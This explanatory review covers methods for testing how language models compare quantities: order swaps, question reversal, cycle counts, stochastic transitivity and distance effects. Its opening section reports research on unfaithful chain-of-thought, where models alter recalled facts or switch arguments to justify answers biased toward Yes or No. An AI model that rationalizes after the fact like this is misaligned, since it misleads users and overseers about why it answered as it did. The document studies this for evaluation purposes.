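1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. Since the right answers are opposite, this is the same as giving one answer, Yes or No, in at least 15 of the 20 replies.
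2. Across all questions with the same attribute and direction, the share of Yes answers differed from 50% by at least five points.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that bias.

The table shows the nine models with the highest rates. The last three columns give the share of each model's unfaithful pairs in which another language model found altered facts, a change of argument, or a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. A pair can show more than one of these.

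| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Altered facts | Changed argument | Contradicted its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 3.25% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
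| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% | 32% |

The other models, all from 2024 or 2025, had rates below 0.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of extended thinking had the lowest rate, 0.04% or two pairs, partly because it often declined to answer. It gave at least one reply without a clear Yes or No on 27.1% of questions. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it did so on only 6.5%, and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose to 0.25%.

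Random sampling explains little of this. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. When the team retested eight models with low rates, using 100 replies per question, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. Offering "N/A" as a third answer reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate to 4.76%, but left GPT-4o-mini's at 12.81% and slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

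In some cases, a model kept the same answer by changing the facts it cited. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the novels *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*, and put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages each time. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it put that book at over 800 pages in seven of ten replies, which led to a Yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages in all ten replies, which also led to a Yes.

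Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did the same with two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999, but its answer about which film came out later depended on the question. It said *Taal* in 25 of 25 replies to one question and *Puratchikkaaran* in 23 of 25 replies to the other. When asked directly for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model said it didn't know if extended thinking was off, and gave five answers ranging from 1987 to 2013 if it was on.

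### Whether the question changes what the model recalls

A model that recalls a date this imprecisely will sometimes contradict itself, as the earlier calculation for noisy recall shows. But if the replies were independent draws from one distribution, both sets would include some that put *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 and some that put it after. Instead, nearly every reply to one question put it earlier and nearly every reply to the other put it later, so the question must have affected the date.

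The model may have leaned towards Yes from the start and produced a date to fit, which Arcuschin and colleagues call implicit post-hoc rationalization. Or the wording may have changed which date the model recalled, and the model then based its answer on comparing the dates. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established whether the answer or the date came first, but they give three reasons to favour rationalization.

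Their first reason is that, for a given attribute and direction, a model tends to err towards Yes or towards No across many unrelated entities. Often it keeps the correct value in one version of the question and changes it in the other. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the team measured each bias on the same answers it then classified. Each combination of attribute and direction has about 83 pairs. If a model answered Yes twice on twelve of them and No twice on four, those pairs alone would shift the share of Yes by nearly five points, and random changes in recall could occasionally produce such an imbalance. Measuring the bias on half of the pairs and classifying the other half would avoid the problem.

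They also trained simple predictors on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B while it processed the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The best predictor explained 67% of the variation in how often the model said Yes to different kinds of question, including kinds left out of the training. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since the team tried many layers and 11 positions in the prompt. The result shows that information about the bias is present before the model starts reasoning, but not that the bias causes the later answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also studied answers that models commit to before they reason, but found such early commitment mostly where the final answer was correct.

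The most direct evidence comes from pairs in which the facts stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash said No in 198 of 200 replies when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and supported this by comparing latitudes. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it said No in 126 of 200 replies, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning between continents. A difference in recall can't explain that change of argument. In the median model, such pairs made up 18% of unfaithful pairs, while 52% involved altered facts without a change of argument, so differences in recall could still explain about half.

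One of the altered-fact cases fits this explanation fairly well. GPT-4o compared the death dates of Zhao E and an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. With Zhao E named first, it always described her as a figure from the Han dynasty, which ended in 220. With the cardinal named first, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six of ten replies. It still answered correctly in seven of those ten, which would be strange if it had changed her identity to defend a wrong answer.

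Both explanations can be true. Asking whether a book is longer may make the model more likely to recall a high page count for it, which would create a yes-bias. An evaluator could test this by showing the model the comparison question but asking only for the two page counts. If the counts still changed with the question's wording, that would show that the wording can alter the recalled values even when the model has no final answer to justify.

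### Facts stated in only one direction

A model may also fail in one direction because its training text stated the comparison only in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the training text put the description first, as in this example, the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the text put the name first, the model almost never did so, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Paraphrases of the training sentences did not help.

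A similar asymmetry appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement given in the prompt, so the failure comes from what it learns in training. More text may not solve the problem, because many facts appear too rarely to occur in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) improved performance on reversed questions by also training models on text in reverse word order, with names kept intact.

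*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the reversal curse for any relation and its inverse, which includes "longer than" and "shorter than". So a model that has memorized "the Danube is longer than the Rhine" might do badly on "Is the Rhine shorter than the Danube?" But this question is easier than Berglund and colleagues' test because both names are in the prompt and the model doesn't have to produce one.

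The reversal curse also affects the possible methods differently. A model that recalls both lengths looks up the same two numbers whichever way the question is phrased, so a lack of reversed statements in its training data should not hurt it. An evaluator could check this by training one model on comparisons of invented rivers stated in only one direction and another on the rivers' lengths, then asking both models all four questions. Only the first model's answers should depend on the direction of its training sentences.

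## Testing many answers for cycles

Order swaps and changes of question direction test one pair of entities at a time. A model could pass both tests on every pair and still say that the Nile is longer than the Danube, the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and the Rhine is longer than the Nile. These answers form a cycle, so they cannot all be true.

### Counting cycles

Three entities make three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of answers. Six of them match the six ways to rank three entities, and two are cycles, one in each direction. Random answers therefore give cycles on 25% of triples, so a cycle rate of 15% is more than half the rate expected by chance.

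If the model has compared every pair, an evaluator only needs to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The number of wins per entity is enough to count them. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one entity beats both of the others, and an entity with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. For n entities, the number of cycles is therefore

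T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − (sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all entities)

If five rivers have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, they form 10 triples. In 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of these, one river beats the other two, so the remaining two triples are cycles.

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency by dividing it by the largest number of cycles possible:

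ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. For the five rivers it is 5, so ζ is 0.6. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large sets ζ is close to 1 minus four times the cycle rate, so a rate of 7% gives a ζ of about 0.72. Random answers have an average ζ of 0.06 with 50 entities but 0.75 with three, so coefficients from sets of very different sizes aren't comparable.

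Liu and colleagues use a measure with a fixed subset size instead. They draw up to 1,000 random subsets of K items and calculate

s_tran(K) = share of the subsets that contain no cycle

K items form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which can be answered in 2^(K(K − 1)/2) ways, and K! of these match a ranking. Random answers are therefore free of cycles in 75% of subsets for K = 3, 37.5% for K = 4 and 11.7% for K = 5. Testing larger subsets produces bigger differences between models' scores. It also detects longer cycles when some pairs are missing, because a cycle of four items then need not contain a cycle of three.

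### Cycles from random variation

Suppose A is longer than B and B is longer than C, and the model gets each pair wrong with probability e_AB, e_BC or e_AC. A cycle arises if both neighbouring pairs are right and the outer pair is wrong, or if both neighbouring pairs are wrong and the outer pair is right. If the errors are independent,

P(cycle) = (1 − e_AB)(1 − e_BC) e_AC + e_AB e_BC (1 − e_AC)

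With 80% accuracy on the neighbouring pairs and 95% on the outer one, this gives

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.032 + 0.038 = 0.07

The model in the earlier example, which recalls each length with a log standard deviation of 0.15, would have roughly these accuracies on rivers of 1,000, 1,200 and 1,440 km. About one in 15 such triples would form a cycle, even though the model only recalls and compares lengths.

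The cycle rate depends heavily on which entities the evaluator picks. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for evenly spaced items, where each new item extends the range. Almost all cycles then involve close neighbours, so the number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, n, while the number of triples grows with n³. The cycle rate therefore falls roughly as 1/n². With the same model, a hundred rivers between 300 and 400 km long would give a much higher rate than a hundred rivers of widely different lengths.

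Pokharel and colleagues tested this prediction on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that judged which homeless household or emergency patient should have priority. The cycle rate stayed about the same as the number of people grew, and they conclude that the models' noise doesn't depend on the gap between items in the way the theory assumes. But they varied the number by drawing random subsets from one set of people. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected cycle rate would stay the same for any model.

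An evaluator can test for noise more directly by estimating the three error probabilities from repeated samples of each entity's recalled value, as described earlier. Summing the formula over all triples then gives the number of cycles expected from noisy recall alone. If the comparison answers contain many more cycles than this, something else is producing the extra ones.

### Answers given as probabilities

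When a model answers each question many times, the results are probabilities instead of a single pattern of answers. Let p(a, b) be the share of answers that name a as larger than b, averaged over both orders, and suppose that p(a, b) and p(b, c) are both at least 1/2. Two versions of transitivity are common for this case.

Weak stochastic transitivity: p(a, c) ≥ 1/2

Strong stochastic transitivity: p(a, c) ≥ the larger of p(a, b) and p(b, c)

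If both neighbouring pairs are at 80%, an outer pair at 95% meets both conditions, one at 70% meets only the weak condition, and one at 40% meets neither. Apart from exact ties, the weak condition fails only when the majority answers form a cycle.

A model that compares equally noisy values meets the strong condition. If some values are noisier than others, the model can violate that condition, as in the earlier example of three cities, but it still meets the weak condition as long as the errors follow a normal distribution.

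A model can violate even the weak condition when its recalled values have two peaks. In the earlier example, a model gives river A's length as 1,000 km in 60% of replies and 1,400 km in the rest, and always gives 1,100 km for river B. If it also gives river C's length as 1,200 km in 60% of replies and 900 km in the rest, and recalls A and C independently, there are four possible combinations of lengths.

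| Recalled length of A | Recalled length of C | Chance | Order, longest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 1,200 km | 36% | C, B, A |
| 1,000 km | 900 km | 24% | B, A, C |
| 1,400 km | 1,200 km | 24% | A, C, B |
| 1,400 km | 900 km | 16% | A, B, C |

A beats C in 64% of comparisons, C beats B in 60%, and B beats A in 60%. The majority answers form a cycle even though the model only recalls two lengths and compares them each time. Repeating the questions more often would only confirm the cycle.

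### Why passing is weak evidence

A stored ordering, a ranking by fame and alphabetical order all contain no cycles. A cycle test can therefore show that the answers fit one ranking, but not what the ranking is based on. It doesn't measure accuracy either. A model that is right on 95% of pairs, with independent errors, gives cycles on nearly 5% of triples, while a fame ranking that is right on 70% of pairs gives none.

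A model can pass a cycle test even if it has no ranking of the entities. Suppose an evaluator lists the rivers, asks about each pair once, and always names the river higher on the list first. A model that always chooses the first name will reproduce the order of the list, with no cycles. If the evaluator shuffles the order of names within each question, the model's choice of river becomes random and its cycle rate rises to 25%. The same happens with a model that answers Yes to every "Is A longer than B?" question. Cycle tests therefore need shuffled names, or both orders of every pair.

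The two best-known studies from 2024 are vulnerable to this problem. Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm presents each pair to the model once, in list order. Their models had all the text in the prompt, so none of the results concern recalled facts. The table gives some of the results for summary coherence.

| Model | Same choice after a swap | No cycle among five, direct answer | No cycle among five, chain of thought |
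|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57.5% | 88.3% | 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 95.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5% | 82.5% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 72.8% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.1% | 94.8% | 74.0% |

The swap results are for direct answers. Mistral-7B changed its choice on 40% of pairs when the two summaries switched positions, but 95% of its subsets had no cycle. A consistent preference for one position would produce both results.

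Chain of thought made cycles more common for every model in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning applies a different standard in each comparison. Reasoning might also have replaced a steady position bias with random variation. With chain of thought, Llama-2-7B still changed its choice after about half of the swaps, but its answers no longer fitted a single ranking.

In the other study, Zhao and colleagues also scored the comparisons from their 1,140 exam questions for transitivity. Random answers scored 59.4, GPT-4o scored 89.1, and the other four models scored between 94.4 and 96.9. These scores are not the share of sets without a cycle, which would be 37.5% for random answers about four options. The team scored each presentation order separately because the answers often changed with the order. But the option higher on the exam's list always came first in one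 order and always second in the other, so a model that chose by position alone would have had a perfect score in both.

Presentation order can also affect whether a set of answers contains a cycle. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4 chose between violations of seven moral principles. At one level of severity, its choices fitted a single ranking in the original order but contained a cycle in the reverse order.

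Newer results on text quality vary too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when judging long answers to questions. The paper excludes triples in which one answer has already won both of its comparisons, so random choices would produce cycles at least a third of the time, rather than 25%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found no cycles after combining both orders, and its results suggest that intransitivity is a weak sign of how good a judge is.

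### Few results on factual attributes

Hardly anyone has published a simple cycle rate for factual attributes such as length or population. Many experiments can't provide one because they ask about too few connected pairs. Lehmann and colleagues paired each of 999 rivers with two others at random, a design that gives only about ten triples in which the model compares all three pairs. Sampling triples and asking about all three pairs in each is a better way to measure a cycle rate than sampling pairs.

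The nearest substitute comes from Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models to reason in writing and then say which of two artworks came out first, which of two historical figures was born first, or how two US cities or states lie relative to each other. Most sets had 20 items, which make 190 pairs, or 380 questions when each pair appears in both orders. The team fitted a single ordering to all the answers, counted the answers that contradicted it, and divided by the number of pairs.

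This score mixes cycles with failed order swaps. A model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%, even if its underlying ranking were consistent. Low scores are easier to interpret. GPT-4o scored zero on the positions of the 20 cities, both east to west and north to south, so its answers contained no cycles and no failed swaps. It scored 4.2% on artworks, which is 8 contradictory answers out of 380, and 13.7% on the older of two sets of historical figures. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7% on the artworks and 9.5% on the same historical figures.

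Smaller models did much worse, partly because of errors in the comparing step. Llama-3-8B scored 82% on the cities' east-west positions but 26% on their north-south positions. Lin and colleagues attribute many such errors to negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91 degrees. A model that always ignored the minus sign would swap east and west but never contradict itself, so these models must have handled the sign differently from one question to the next.

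The team also trained Llama-3-8B on the dates and coordinates themselves. Its accuracy on the cities' coordinates rose to 100%, but its inconsistency when comparing cities also rose, by about three points. Knowing the values was evidently not enough to make the comparisons consistent.

### What a cycle can mean

The most common cause of cycles is noise in the model's answers when two items have close values. Most of these cycles disappear if the evaluator asks each question many times and takes the majority answer.

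Cycles that arise because the model uses different cues for different pairs persist when the questions are repeated. For example, a model might know which of two rivers in the same country is longer, but go by fame when the rivers are in different countries. Rivers A and B are in one country, and A is longer. River C is in another country, and is less famous than B but more famous than A. The model will answer A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Memorized comparisons can also cause persistent cycles when they cover only some of the pairs.

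Greedy decoding helps separate these causes because it removes sampling noise. If a model still produces a cycle, it can't have compared three fixed values correctly. Either the value it recalled for a river changed depending on the other river in the question, or it compared the values incorrectly, or it based its answer on something other than values.

A third possibility is that the model's answers mix several orderings. Each ordering has no cycles, but the mixture can have them, just as voters who each have consistent preferences can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote. Chawla and colleagues examined this in September 2026 with their comparisons of US city populations and isotope half-lives. They also ran two preference tasks, about jokes and moral dilemmas.

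Their test for a single ranking measures how far answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. With a, b and c in order of their overall share of wins, the shortfall of a triple is

max(p(a, b), p(b, c)) − p(a, c), or zero if this is negative

The team averaged this over all triples and compared it with answers simulated from one ranking plus equal noise. They then fitted a model with up to five orderings, in which each answer comes from ordering k with probability π_k:

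p(a, b) = sum over k of π_k × (α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θ_ak − θ_bk))

Here θ_ak is the score of item a in ordering k, and α_k is the share of answers that are coin tosses. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The effective number of orderings is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally.

| Model | Effective orderings, populations | Effective orderings, half-lives | Excess shortfall, populations |
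|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.030 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.063 |

The last column is the observed average shortfall minus the simulated one, taken as the median over eight combinations of wording and order. Two recent models, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, came closest to a single ranking of the cities. (The fit for Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives was unreliable.) A model can follow a single ranking even if that ranking is poor. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives switch between several rankings, while models without it settle on one uninformative ranking.

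The two measures don't agree well. Gemma 3 12B departed further from a single noisy ranking than DeepSeek-R1 14B, yet the fit gave Gemma one ordering and DeepSeek-R1 three. Something other than multiple orderings must explain Gemma's larger departure, perhaps uneven noise or cues specific to certain pairs. The fit also pooled all four wordings, so some of the orderings could belong to different wordings.

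Predicting held-out answers is a stricter test. When the team held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, several orderings predicted the missing answers clearly better than one for half-lives, but only slightly better or no better for populations. The evidence for several orderings of cities therefore comes more from particular examples. The clearest is Denver, which DeepSeek-R1's orderings place very differently. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. An appendix gives the same model's overall rate as 42% without explaining the difference, so the contrast between Denver and the other cities is more useful than the rates themselves. Qwen 2.5 14B's orderings differed similarly in where they placed Louisville.

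Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion about specific items and make no claim about the mechanism. The pattern is compatible with recall-then-compare. In the example of rivers A, B and C, separate recall of two uncertain lengths produced four orderings, which someone fitting only the comparison answers could have mistaken for four rankings held by the model. Sampling the recalled values could help distinguish these two explanations. If the model recalls each city's population independently, the separate values should predict how often it ranks Denver above Louisville. If it switches between whole rankings, the two cities' positions will vary together, and the prediction should fail on pairs where both are uncertain.

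## How answers depend on the gap between the two values

Models change more of their answers after an order swap when the two values are close, and most cycles from random variation also involve close values. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people in the 1960s and took it as evidence about how people compare numbers. Researchers can run the same test on language models, but several quite different processes can produce the pattern.

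### Distance, size and ratio

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, asked how educated adults decide which of two digits is larger. People might compare digits as they compare physical stimuli, such as the lengths of two lines. They might instead remember which digit is larger in each pair, or calculate the answer, for example by counting from one digit to the other. Adults almost never get the answer wrong, so the researchers measured how long they took. People were slower when the digits were close, such as 5 and 6, than when they were far apart, such as 1 and 9, a pattern called the distance effect. Memorization doesn't obviously explain why 5 and 6 should take longer, and many psychologists concluded that people convert digits into approximate magnitudes.

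Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, list two related effects. The size effect is that, for the same difference, people compare small numbers faster than large ones, so 1 and 2 are easier than 8 and 9. The ratio effect is that difficulty depends on the ratio between the numbers. A formula that Moyer and Landauer used, as given in *Further insights into the operation of the Chinese number system*, covers all three:

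time = a + k × log(L / (L − S))

L is the larger number, S is the smaller, and a and k are constants. The fraction L/(L − S) is 9/8 for 1 and 9, 2 for 1 and 2, and 9 for 8 and 9. It equals 1/(1 − S/L), so it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

Weber's law, which dates from 1834, describes the same regularity for weights, lengths and many other stimuli. The smallest difference people can reliably detect is a fixed proportion of the magnitude. Someone who can barely tell 10 dots from 12 should also barely be able to tell 100 from 120.

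Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, explains this with a log-compressed scale. Each time a person sees n dots, the brain produces an internal value drawn from a normal distribution with

mean = ln n and standard deviation = w

On this scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The constant w is the Weber fraction. If r is the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, Thurstone's formula gives the chance of a correct comparison as

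P(correct) = Φ(ln r / (w√2))

Dehaene puts the Weber fraction of human adults at about 0.15 to 0.20. At 0.20, a person comparing two numbers is right 57% of the time when one is 5% larger, 74% when it is 20% larger and 92% when it is 50% larger.

Dehaene shows that a linear scale whose noise grows in proportion to the number predicts almost the same accuracy as a logarithmic scale. For a ratio of 1.2 and a Weber fraction of 0.20, both predict 74% accuracy. We therefore can't conclude from a model's accuracy that it has a log-compressed scale, even if that accuracy follows Weber's law perfectly.

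### How to test a model

In a random set of pairs, larger differences usually come with larger ratios. To find out which of the two affects the answers, an evaluator needs some pairs with the same difference but different ratios, and others with the same ratio but varying differences. The table gives the accuracy that two kinds of recall error would produce. One kind is proportional to the river's length, with a Weber fraction of 0.20. The other has a standard deviation of 100 km for every river.

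| Lengths | Difference | Ratio | Proportional error | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 300 km | 100 km | 1.50 | 92% | 76% |
| 1,000 and 1,100 km | 100 km | 1.10 | 63% | 76% |
| 2,000 and 2,100 km | 100 km | 1.05 | 57% | 76% |
| 200 and 240 km | 40 km | 1.20 | 74% | 61% |
| 1,000 and 1,200 km | 200 km | 1.20 | 74% | 92% |
| 5,000 and 6,000 km | 1,000 km | 1.20 | 74% | nearly 100% |

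Reaction times are no use here, because a language model does the same amount of computation for an easy pair as for a hard one of the same length. Accuracy can replace them. *Congruency and distance effects vary*, a study of people, uses

distance effect = (accuracy on far pairs − accuracy on near pairs) / mean accuracy

If the model gets nearly everything right, log-odds are more informative, since probabilities of 99% and 99.99% correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2.

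Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, asked the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3 yes-or-no questions about which of two animals was bigger or smaller. The animals ranged from an ant to a whale, and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers divided the probability of the right answer by the combined probability of Yes and No. The result was higher when the animals were further apart in size.

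Number words produced a distance effect too, but GPT-3 didn't quite follow Weber's law. Adding the word "hundred" to both numbers made it more confident, although two hundred and three hundred have the same ratio as two and three. The distance effect was absent for letters of the alphabet and reversed for months. GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months, perhaps because it had memorized their order from text that lists them in sequence.

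The animal result comes closest to a comparison of recalled facts, since the prompt gave no sizes. But Shaki and colleagues measured distance in steps along a list of animals, and chose one of the lists so that the steps were roughly equal in people's ratings of size. A model that knew only the order of those animals could have produced the same curve.

### Logarithmic spacing inside the models

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) looked for both a log-compressed scale and the matching behaviour in small open models from 2024, mainly Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences, extracted the models' internal vectors for the numbers, and measured the distance between each pair of vectors, then did the same for durations from a second to a year and physical distances from a metre to 1,000 km.

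In both models, for all three kinds of quantity and in all 16 later layers, the distances between vectors fitted differences between the values' logs better than plain differences. For numbers in Llama, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with log differences and 0.51 to 0.69 with plain differences. Cacioli suggests that this comes from the training text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. A system that has to represent common values precisely would space small numbers further apart. He didn't train models on text with a different mix of numbers, so this explanation is plausible but not directly tested.

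Other methods give less uniform results. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reduced the internal vectors to positions on a line. The spacing was compressed along the direction in which the vectors varied most, but not along the direction that best predicted the numbers. Even along the first direction, the degree of compression differed between models, and in Llama-3.1-8B the positions only loosely followed the order of the numbers. Hu and colleagues found clear distance and ratio effects in the similarity of the vectors for 1 to 9, but in Qwen2.5-Math the size effect appeared in only some tasks.

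### Behaviour that doesn't match the spacing

Cacioli then asked the models questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3.00. From these answers he estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the range he cites for people, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36.

That estimate fits the answers poorly. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, accuracy should rise from 57% to nearly 100% over the same ratios. Llama was much more accurate than that on close pairs and much less accurate on distant ones. Its accuracy at a ratio of 1.05 would fit a Weber fraction of 0.05, and its accuracy at 3.00 would fit one of 0.63. Two kinds of error together would explain this better. If about 22% of the answers were random guesses at every ratio, and the rest came from a scale with a Weber fraction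 of about 0.04, accuracy would be close to the observed figures at both ends.

Llama was also right 99.9% of the time when both numbers were plain digits, so its errors probably arose when it interpreted expressions like "three dozen". It could evidently compare digits exactly despite a compressed scale. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, had a similar Weber fraction (0.18) but was very confident in its answers.

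Mistral's vectors had the same logarithmic spacing, but its accuracy followed the difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio, and its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53. It scored exactly 50% on plain digits because it always chose the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has no working way to use its magnitudes in comparisons. The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause of the 50% score, because Mistral was right on 74.8% of the written expressions and both main models scored above 97% on plain digits in another part of the study.

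Llama and Mistral were both at chance on durations and distances, despite the logarithmic spacing. These questions mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at converting the units rather than at comparing the magnitudes. The models' vectors for equal quantities in different units were less similar than those for different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

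To find out whether the models use the logarithmic scale, he shifted their internal states along the direction that best predicted the log of a number and measured the change in the answer's probability. At layer 5 of Llama, this had 4.07 times the effect of a shift in a random direction, though it changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points on average. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the ratio was only 1.22. The model may already have made the comparison by then, or it may use the information at that layer in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't affect.

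### Numbers as strings of digits

A model may also treat a number partly as text. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with the distance between the numbers on a log scale and with the edit distance, which is how many digits must be changed, added or removed to turn one number into the other. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1, because only one digit differs.

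On average, log distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Telling the models that the inputs were integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it. Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar mixture of the two distances.

Shared digits can lead a model to choose the wrong number. In one test, a model had to choose between compounds at 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. The right choice is 791, which is closer, but 685 shares more digits with the target. On three-digit numbers like these, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly 36.9% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11.4% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five digits, the rates rose to 47.0%, 19.0% and 0.4%.

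Similar digits can also produce what looks like a distance effect. *Arabic digits and spoken number words* describes an experiment by Cohen in which people judged whether two digits were the same. The digits' physical similarity and numerical distance are highly correlated, but physical similarity predicted response times better. For river lengths, an evaluator could compare pairs such as 1,980 and 2,020 km with pairs such as 1,940 and 1,980 km, which have almost the same ratio but share more digits.

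### Quantities with units

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (June 2026) provides a different explanation for errors near equality. Sasaki and colleagues asked seven Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The true margin between two quantities is the difference between their logs after conversion to a common unit:

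margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r is the numeral, s is the size of the unit, and logs are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numerals contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. In every model, accuracy was high when the margin was far from zero and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. On its own, this pattern is consistent with the models converting both quantities to a common scale and comparing them with some noise.

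The team then tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. R² is the share of the variation in the model's preference that a predictor explains. Close pairs are those with a margin of at most 0.2, which corresponds to a ratio of up to about 1.6.

| Predictor | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
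| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the numeral gap and the unit gap | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which side has the larger numeral and which the larger unit | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The last predictor uses signed cues, which give the direction of a difference but not its size. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first quantity has the larger numeral but the second has the larger unit, so the two cues point in opposite directions.

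When two nearly equal lengths are given in different metric units, the numeral and the unit always favor different answers. Metric units of length differ by a factor of at least 10, so a quantity with both the larger numeral and the larger unit must be more than 10 times as large as the other. A model that always gives more weight to the unit will be right on only about half of these close pairs if the evaluator has balanced them. Its accuracy will fall near equality even though it never estimates how large either quantity is.

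The true margin has a low R² partly because the pairs were selected to be close, so the margin hardly varies among them. Two crude cues explain 76% of the variation across the same pairs, which is stronger evidence against the idea that the model compares noisy magnitudes. If it did, the direction of each cue should do little to predict its answers on these pairs.

The causal tests suggest only that the model handles numerals and units separately. Sasaki and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal state with parts from other questions, and could steer the answer best through the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. They calculated the expected answer by adding the two differences, which is the correct rule, so the tests don't suggest that the model combines them wrongly. They also note that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

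### What a distance effect can prove

A distance effect shows that a model's answers depend on something related to the gap between the values. The effect can come from approximate magnitudes, noisy recall of exact numbers or conflicting cues, but not from position bias alone if the order of names is balanced.

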